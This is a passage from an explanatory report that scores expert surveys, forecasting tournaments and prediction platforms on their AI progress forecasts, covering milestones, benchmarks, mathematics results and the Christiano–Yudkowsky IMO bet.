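1. Fit a smooth probability curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers.
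2. For every future year, average the probabilities from all the curves.
3. Find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

That year may not be any expert's own estimate, although people often quote it as the date experts expect. Suppose 15 of 100 researchers are sure a task will be feasible within four years, and the other 85 are sure it will take more than twenty. The combined curve gives a 15% chance within four years, a figure none of them believes. A curve can therefore be wide because the experts are unsure, because they disagree, or both.

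Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgement calls, so different choices give different dates from the same survey. Levermore quotes 2056 as the 2016 survey's median forecast for human-level AI, the middle answer from people who had to name a date, but averaging everyone's curves gives 2061.

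### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Levermore's 2023 scorecard covers the survey's 32 narrower milestones, such as transcribing speech or winning at StarCraft. He allowed laboratories a year to turn a feasible task into a public result, so his February 2023 scorecard tested forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey. By his count, the experts had expected about nine milestones by then, and ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.19.

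He then changed two verdicts after a reader challenged them. He decided that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players, but that it could explain its moves in a game. This raised the score to 0.21. The StarCraft correction had no effect, because the experts had given that milestone a 50% chance, and a 50% forecast scores the same whichever way the question resolves. The increase came from the other milestone, which they had given a chance of about 10%.

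Levermore also calculated how the experts would have done if they had expected everything later or sooner. With the corrected verdicts, the scores are:

| Change to every forecast date | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

The survey's forecasts show little bias in either direction up to early 2023. But their score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, which gives a skill score of 0.16 against that baseline.

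The reason is that the experts confidently predicted against several milestones that then happened. Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, and 24 of the 32 were rounded to 10%. Six of those 24 milestones happened. Each added 0.81 to the total penalty, and together they made up about 70% of it. Seven more forecasts were rounded to 50%, so on those the experts did no better than the baseline.

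The rounding made little difference. Reading each probability off a straight line between the experts' stated points gives a score of about 0.22. A forecaster who gave every milestone the same 29% chance would also have scored 0.22. The experts had the overall rate of progress about right, but their attempts to predict which milestones would come first barely improved their score.

Six achievements surprised the experts: making a video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended questions, answering questions that have no settled answer, and explaining moves in games. Four milestones that they had given at least a 50% chance did not happen: beating the best StarCraft players, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry. The experts had underestimated language models and overestimated game-playing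 systems and robots, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

All of this depends heavily on how each milestone was judged, and Levermore's own 90% range for the number that had happened was 7 to 15.

### The milestones by December 2026

A milestone's even-odds date is the year by which the survey gave it a 50% chance of being reached. That date had passed by late 2026 for 28 of the 32 milestones from 2016. Not all of them can be scored, partly because nobody has publicly attempted some of the tasks. The table shows software and mathematics milestones with reasonably clear evidence.

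| Milestone | Survey | Even-odds date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2019 | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 | On time |
| Write simple Python programs | 2016 | 2026 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 | 5 years early |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2016 | 2026 | OpenAI's Whisper did so in 2022 | 4 years early |
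| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2051 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 | 26 years early |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 | 24 years early |
| Win at Angry Birds | 2016 | 2020 | No public success by February 2023 | Late |
| Beat the best StarCraft players half the time | 2016 | 2021 | No public success by February 2023 | Late |

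Both late milestones in the table are games. They may be late partly because laboratories lost interest in them, since a laboratory that could have won at Angry Birds may never have tried.

Respondents to the 2023 survey also gave at least even odds that AI would be able to do each of two substantial software tasks by 2028: building a website that processes payments, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. By November 2026, leading models could finish software tasks that take a person about a week, so both tasks very probably became feasible earlier than forecast.

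Forecasts in the 2022 survey seem to have proved wrong almost immediately. One critic, who had also tried to score the 2016 forecasts and found them well calibrated, noticed that the 2022 respondents put several milestones about five years away that ChatGPT reached within months. AI had already reached at least one of them before the survey came out. He concluded that the 2016 respondents had probably been lucky.

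By contrast, the experts' forecast for one physical task was clearly too early. In 2016 they gave even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well as a person by early 2022. Levermore found no such robot a year after that date, and respondents to the 2023 survey still put it up to ten years away. Two other physical milestones, assembling any LEGO set and outrunning people over five kilometres, had even-odds dates in mid-2026. Levermore allows an extra year, so neither is overdue until mid-2027. The 2023 respondents also expected a robot to be able to wire a new house by 2040, but it is too early to score that forecast.

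An overall score for these surveys is misleading because the errors on language, code and mathematics run in the opposite direction from the error on laundry. The average therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the organisers happened to ask.

### Open problems in mathematics

The largest errors concern research mathematics. The 2016 respondents expected AI to take 50 years to produce and prove theorems good enough for the top journals. By 2023 the estimate for proving such theorems was 22 years, or 2045. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a mathematician at Anthropic announced in July that Claude Fable had found a counterexample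 to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes AI's contributions to research mathematics by July 2026 as significant and autonomous.

The 2016 wording is harder to satisfy because it also required AI to come up with the theorems and to do so routinely. Disproving a conjecture that a person proposed meets only part of it.

The milestone on long-standing unsolved problems does not have this difficulty. The surveys gave as an example the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each. In 2023, respondents gave AI even odds of reaching this milestone within 27 years. Todd reports that when AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median forecast was about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid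 flow, in September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

The expected wait was about nine times as long as the actual wait in the 2023 survey and about seventeen times as long in the 2024 survey. The experts' expected date moved four years later between the two surveys, although the event was less than two years away at the time of the second.

A median of 27 years still leaves some chance of an early solution. If the chance had been the same every year, a 50% chance within 27 years would imply about a 7% chance within the first three. A forecaster who gives 7% to something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.86 and a logarithmic score of −2.7, which is bad but not absurd. Todd, a well-informed forecaster who expected faster progress than most, also gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between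 answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### How far the dates move

The surveys' most quoted figure is the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The last two surveys were about fourteen months apart, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

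The 2023 survey invited people from more conferences, but this doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest. Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less, by an average of one year. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11.

The wording of a question can change a forecast more than a year of news does. Grace and colleagues also asked when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The even-odds date was 2116, almost 70 years later than the date for machines doing every task. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because occupations are made up of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

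The researchers don't know why. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, or they may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions to ignore this. Those who were asked about occupations had also just considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last taken over by machines. Thinking about these examples may have made full automation seem further off.

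Asking about fixed probabilities rather than fixed years also has a large effect. In 2023, respondents asked for the date of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a combined answer of 17 years, compared with 34 years for those asked for the chance by certain years. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts used both formats each time, so the shift is real, but the date of 2047 depends partly on weighting the two formats equally.

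The framing of a question can also make researchers with the same beliefs look like better or worse forecasters. In 2016 one group gave AI a 50% chance of composing a top-forty hit within ten years. The other group, asked directly for the chance within ten years, gave a median of 27.5%. The first group's Brier score is 0.25 whether or not AI had become able to write such a song by the deadline in mid-2026. The second group's is 0.53 if it had and 0.08 if it had not.

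The direction of the effect varies. Levermore checked ten of the narrow milestones and found that the fixed-years format gave a later forecast for five, the same one for three and an earlier one for two. Effects can be much larger when people estimate small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were almost a million times lower when they were first shown the odds of some other unlikely events.

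### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Surveys taken years apart, with different respondents and vaguely worded tasks, are hard to score. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to avoid some of these problems. The institute asks the same people new questions every month or so, most of them with clear rules for resolution, and plans to continue until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project and its first results.

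The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also asks 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. It found hardly any difference between how fast people at AI companies and economists expected AI to progress. In 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, only 32 differences (7.8%) were statistically significant, not much more than the 5% that chance alone would produce. The public expected less progress than the experts on most questions.

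#### Mathematics

The panel's second survey, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), ran in August and September 2025 and asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median among the 277 experts who answered was 60% by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

The Navier–Stokes result came about a year later, so the 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16. A forecast of 81% gets 0.04, and one of 30% gets 0.49. These scores overstate the panel's accuracy because they ignore that the result came fourteen years before the deadline. If the yearly chance had been constant, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would have implied only about a 6% chance in the first year.

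The panel was still less pessimistic than the AI Impacts respondents, whose even-odds dates were in the 2050s. Some of the difference may be due to the wording, since assisting with a proof is easier for AI than finding one alone.

Forecasts for FrontierMath were also much too low. Todd, a panel member, expected a best score of 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most other members' forecasts. The best score had already reached 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%, a level he had not expected until about 2030.

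#### Programming

The fourth survey, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, included LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

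The result is less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader of that article noted that the test contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the institute asked the question, each of the four best models had solved just one, and together they had solved three different problems. A forecast of 14% therefore means about two problems, and one extra success adds almost seven points. Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems, so an unlucky draw of problems is a poor explanation for the experts' error.

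#### Time horizons

The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

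An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is about 1.2 doublings, and Mythos had made almost 90% of that increase with more than seven months left. In November, METR measured the 50% horizon of the newest models at about a working week, so the final 80% horizon is very likely to exceed the experts' median. Todd had forecast 6 hours.

The panel's longer-range forecast implied a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would take three or four years to grow by a factor of 2.4, doubling roughly every two and a half to three years. METR's record at the time showed doublings every four to seven months. The superforecasters' date was 2028 and the public's was 2037, so all three groups expected growth to slow considerably.

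#### AI as a forecaster

ForecastBench, another of the institute's projects, compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. In the fifth survey, published in February 2026, the median date for AI to beat the superforecasters was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

The institute described the superforecasters as the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this description in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It pointed out that many superforecasters expected an early AI win for reasons that had little to do with skill. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, which suit machines, and if organisers test enough systems, one may eventually pass the mark by chance.

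By July 2026 the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The difference between one leading system, Cassi AI, and the superforecasters was well within what chance could produce. The experts' question was about beating the superforecasters, so it may still be open, but their date of 2030 already looks too late.

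#### Artificial general intelligence

The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) remain unscored. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

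The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, an even chance that it would arrive by 2050. The superforecasters' figures were 80% and 2047. Because the experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the two probabilities must be multiplied, which gives a 40% chance by 2050. News reports can easily present it as 50%. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, so the unconditional even-odds date would be around 2057.

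The panel's date is ten years later than the one in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, even though AI had improved a great deal in between and the panel's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work. The gap must come from differences in the respondents and the questions, so neither date reliably shows when experts as a profession expect human-level AI.

The panel has come to expect a larger impact from AI. The institute asked members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among members who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

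### The dispute over the three scenarios

One of the panel's most quoted results did not mean what the institute first reported. In the first survey, panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. The institute announced that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

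The panel had instead forecast what percentage of its members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Critics objected that reality could match the rapid scenario better than the other two without closely resembling it, so the announcement needed to mention the "best match" rule. Their more serious objection was that an expected share of votes is not a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win.

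The same answer can therefore represent very different beliefs. One expert might answer 23% because they are certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. Another might give the same answer because they see a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone would choose "rapid", and expect no one to choose it otherwise.

A researcher at the institute defended the design, arguing that questions about the overall level of AI progress have no objective test and that resolving them by the panel's later verdict lets the institute reward accurate answers. But the institute accepted that its description was wrong. By early December 2025 it had changed both the report and its public summary to say that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario.

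Critics also thought that the slow scenario assumed too much, leaving no suitable option for someone who expected AI to stall. In that scenario, AI handles about half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. The institute's researcher replied that members only had to choose the closest match, and that some of them believed AI had already reached the slow scenario. Software has since advanced much faster than that scenario required, at least on METR's well-specified tasks. The scenario combined easy and hard predictions, so the two sides may also have been thinking of different parts of it.

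The ambiguity also affects later forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth survey, on catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions. The tenth, from June and July 2026, collected forecasts that depend on how fast AI progresses by 2030. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. At most one of those two forecasts can be scored, and only after someone decides which kind of progress took place.

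The institute does not appear to have published an accuracy report for the whole panel yet. Until it does, the misses on mathematics, programming and time horizons probably exaggerate the panel's bias, because a forecast for the end of 2026 or 2030 can fail early only if progress is faster than expected. Forecasts that overestimated progress will not count as failures until their deadlines pass.

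## Paid forecasters and tournaments, 2021 to 2025

Most survey respondents earn nothing extra for being right. Since 2021, several organisations have tried to get better AI forecasts by paying people for accuracy and by recruiting forecasters with good records on other subjects.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters compete for prize money. He asked for the best score that any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The other two tested vision. In Something Something v2, a model identifies the action in a short video. In a version of CIFAR-10, it classifies small pictures altered to fool it.

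Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each yearly forecast. Such platforms usually pay under a proper scoring rule.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Error | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low | No |
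| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low | Yes |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high | Yes |

A well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of four 90% ranges only about one time in twenty. Only the forecast for robustness, a model's resistance to deliberate tricks, was too high. Steinhardt was worried that capabilities had improved more than expected while a safety property had improved less, but a small error on one benchmark is weak evidence of a general pattern.

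The forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH. The best score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and they expected it to rise by about 6 points by June 2022. It rose by 43, a pace ratio of 7.5, or 3.9 when measured in log-odds. They had forecast 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so the June 2022 score almost reached their forecast for 2025.

The timing exaggerates the first-year error. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google model published on 30 June, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, puts the previous record at about 7%. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% for mathematics would have looked slightly too optimistic until the next year's results.

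Low pay and poor software explain only part of the failure. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, who published his own forecasts for the contest, thought this might have made him miss the MMLU question, but that he would have missed MATH anyway. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. They could enter any range, but the June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

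AI researchers had expected even less. Steinhardt was startled in 2021 that the forecasters predicted more than 50% by 2025. One of his doctoral students, Alexander Wei, predicted 30% for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Wei recalled this in a post, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, announcing that an OpenAI model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

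The forecasters had some reasons for caution. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that much better scores would need new methods. But few researchers had yet worked on the test, so nobody knew how much a determined attempt could achieve. On LAMBADA, an earlier test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who had looked at how other new benchmarks fared would probably have given a much wider range of scores for MATH.

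### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. Metaculus users answered the same questions, and Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August to answer them. All of them knew about Minerva when they made their forecasts.

The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. It came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. GPT-4 also set the MMLU record of 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. He judged that the Metaculus forecast, which was similar but slightly higher, had done a little better than his.

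Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, giving a narrower range that contained the result, but the MMLU result was far outside their range. In July 2022, their median MMLU forecast for the following summer was 72.5%. Steinhardt objected at the time that combining two existing techniques, Minerva's and Chinchilla's, should already give 74.2%. One participant in the contest suggested that Hypermind's display of current scores may have pulled less informed forecasters' estimates towards those scores.

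Steinhardt had combined trends with a list of possible causes. For MATH, he estimated how many points might come from larger models, more mathematical training data and better ways of prompting a model to reason in steps, and he could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was 18. Most of the improvements on his list happened, although he had expected only some to, and he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more general text. His success covers only two questions, but he published his reasoning in advance, so readers can see that he was right largely for the reasons he gave.

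His MATH result also depended on the contest's rules, which did not allow calculators or training on certain data. Under looser rules, the same forecasts would have looked too low. OpenAI had a method that added about 10 points but broke the data rule, and by August a version of GPT-4 that could run code had reached 84.3%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence for improvement is thin, because Steinhardt's first-year view of experts drew on casual conversations, whereas in the second year he compared formal forecasts from people who had chosen to make them. He thinks this self-selection and the extra effort may both have helped the second-year forecasts.

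### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The second-year comparison included forecasts from a much larger project. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about human extinction. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

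The organisers hoped that people who disagreed would persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes. Each probability is best read as the chance of progress at least as fast as what happened. QuALITY is a test made up of questions about long passages of text.

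| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a well-calibrated forecaster, probabilities of this kind average about 50%. If the four outcomes were independent, such a forecaster would average as low as the superforecasters about once in 1,000 times, and as low as the experts about once in 25. The real odds are less extreme because all four outcomes depended on the same general improvement in language models. Still, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were clearly further off.

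At least one participant in the tournament cited Steinhardt's first-year results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". By August 2023 there were also signs that the tournament's forecasts were too low. Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts' 95th percentile. Each chance should have been 5% if that group's range was right.

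### Superforecasters and domain experts

Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better than the superforecasters simply because they heard about Minerva in time. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only five points above the score Minerva had just reached. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stages, but they were still too low.

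Other information was secret. One participant withdrew from the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score, many months before OpenAI published it. The remaining forecasters were thus partly guessing at a result OpenAI already had, which they could not have worked out through general forecasting skill.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

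The experts' advantage on AI could reflect enthusiasm for their own subject as much as better knowledge of it. In both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

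The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that accuracy on the short-range questions would help settle who was right about the distant future, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

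### Why simple rules beat most individuals

Over the 38 questions, the typical individual failed to beat either of two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat "the trend continues".

Taking the median forecast helps when some forecasts are too high and others are too low. Suppose five people forecast scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. If the result is 60, they are off by 12 points on average, but the median is exactly right. If the result is 90, the average error and the median's error are both 30 points. On the AI benchmarks, most forecasters were too low, so pooling their answers could not remove the main error.

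The success of the simple rules does not transfer directly to AI either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting "no change" works very well when the question is whether a country will use a nuclear weapon next year. On the MATH benchmark, it would have given 6.9% for June 2022, which was even further off than Hypermind's forecast of 12.7%.

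Extending the latest jump would have overshot instead. After Minerva, a forecaster who expected MATH scores to rise by another 43 points would have predicted 94% for June 2023, while one who expected no change would have predicted 50%. The result was 69.6%, about 24 points below the first forecast and 19 above the second, and it fell near the middle of Steinhardt's distribution. Thinking about causes beat both rules here, but this is a single case that followed an unusually large jump.

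### Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Two writers on AI safety, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also disagreed publicly about the tournament's most surprising AI outcome. They had long argued about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden leaps, and in November 2021 they looked for a prediction on which they differed.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The original challenge also required the developer to publish the AI's code beforehand, but Yudkowsky set this condition aside as a practical obstacle and kept his estimate that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025.

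Christiano expected the hardest problems to be very difficult for machines, and gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest one in any of those years. He rated gold more likely because of luck. Contestants can sometimes win it by solving four or five of the six problems, many geometry problems and inequalities can be solved by routine calculation, and the AI would have four chances at a favourable set. He gave silver or bronze perhaps a 20% chance.

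Some readers thought his figure for gold was too low. One, who had helped select problems for another olympiad, argued that a geometry program could already score 14 of the 42 points. He or she also put the chance that AI could solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024 above 50%. Another reader believed that most people working in deep learning would give a higher probability than Yudkowsky's 16%.

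#### What happened

In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 28 points, a silver-medal score one short of gold. But experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days.

A year later the company entered a version of its Gemini model that worked in ordinary language. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it solved five problems perfectly within the 4.5-hour limit for each session. The contest's coordinators graded its solutions and awarded 35 points. OpenAI had announced the same score for an experimental model a few days earlier. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes OpenAI as saying that its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access.

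Thirty-five was also the lowest score that earned gold that year, so one lost point would have meant silver. The result may overstate how suddenly AI improved. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that Gemini's performance realised potential that earlier models already had. The best publicly available model before the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one of the harder problems when testers took the best of four attempts, and earned substantial partial credit on two easier ones.

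Christiano was right about the other half of his prediction. Neither company's model solved problem 6, which counted as the hardest under his rule.

#### Scoring the forecasts

The July 2025 result gives the forecasts these scores:

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | −3.8 |
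| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | −2.5 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | −2.5 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | −1.8 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.7 |

The superforecasters did only a little worse than the experts on the Brier score, but the gap is wider on the logarithmic score because the experts had given the outcome almost four times the probability. Comparing the tournament's participants with Christiano and Yudkowsky slightly favours the participants, who made their final forecasts after Minerva, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky had stated theirs months before it.

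Christiano had worked out in advance how much the result should count. Yudkowsky had considered a gold medal twice as likely as Christiano had, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, doubling his weight relative to Christiano's for anyone who had trusted them equally. Without a gold, Christiano's relative weight would have grown by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. He added that it would be reasonable to adjust much less, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. He also said that a gold medal might raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

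One event can't show that an 8% forecast was badly calibrated, because events given that probability should happen about one time in twelve. The evidence of bias is stronger for the tournament's superforecasters and domain experts, because both groups also made forecasts that were too low on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

Some crowds were more hopeful. Traders on the play-money site Manifold bet on the same disagreement in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The price was 58% at one early point, and one reader of Christiano's post pushed it down to 40%. Even 40% gives a Brier score of 0.36, far better than any of the named forecasters' scores. But one person could move the price that far, so it was hardly a considered judgement, and the same reader expected the bet to lock up the money for a long time.

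Metaculus instead asked its users for a date, and specified an open-source AI, which is a stricter condition. After Minerva, their median moved from about ten years away to about seven, or roughly 2029. A later, undated forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had a median of April 2026, with the middle half of the distribution running from February 2025 to March 2028. The crowd moved its forecast several years earlier as evidence arrived, but its 2022 forecast was still much too late.

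### Metaculus's wider record on AI

Metaculus has asked far more AI questions than any of these contests, and its record is less one-sided. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, used the community forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a given date, forecasters expected about 17 of the developments to happen, and 11 did. If the forecast probabilities were right and the outcomes were independent, 11 or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.203.

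This is the opposite of the bias in the MATH forecasts. Dillon's questions mostly covered short periods (the median was 77 days), and some developments did not happen for reasons unrelated to AI ability. In one case nobody seems to have tried to improve a score, and in another a team met the technical requirement but never submitted the work to a journal. Benchmarks that every large laboratory wants to beat, such as MATH after 2021, do not have this problem.

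The forecasts on Dillon's 16 numerical questions were seriously overconfident. Only two outcomes fell inside the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly about once in 500 times. Dillon notes that both of these outcomes concerned the number of papers on a subject, which changes fairly steadily. The forecasts had no overall bias, since half of the outcomes pointed to faster progress than forecast and half to slower.

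Metaculus published a review of its AI forecasts in 2023, in response to a claim that they were "near chance". The review covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. For the numerical questions it used the continuous ranked probability score, which treats a distribution as a series of yes-or-no forecasts ("will the value be below 10? below 11?") and averages their Brier scores.

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions | Numerical questions |
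|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
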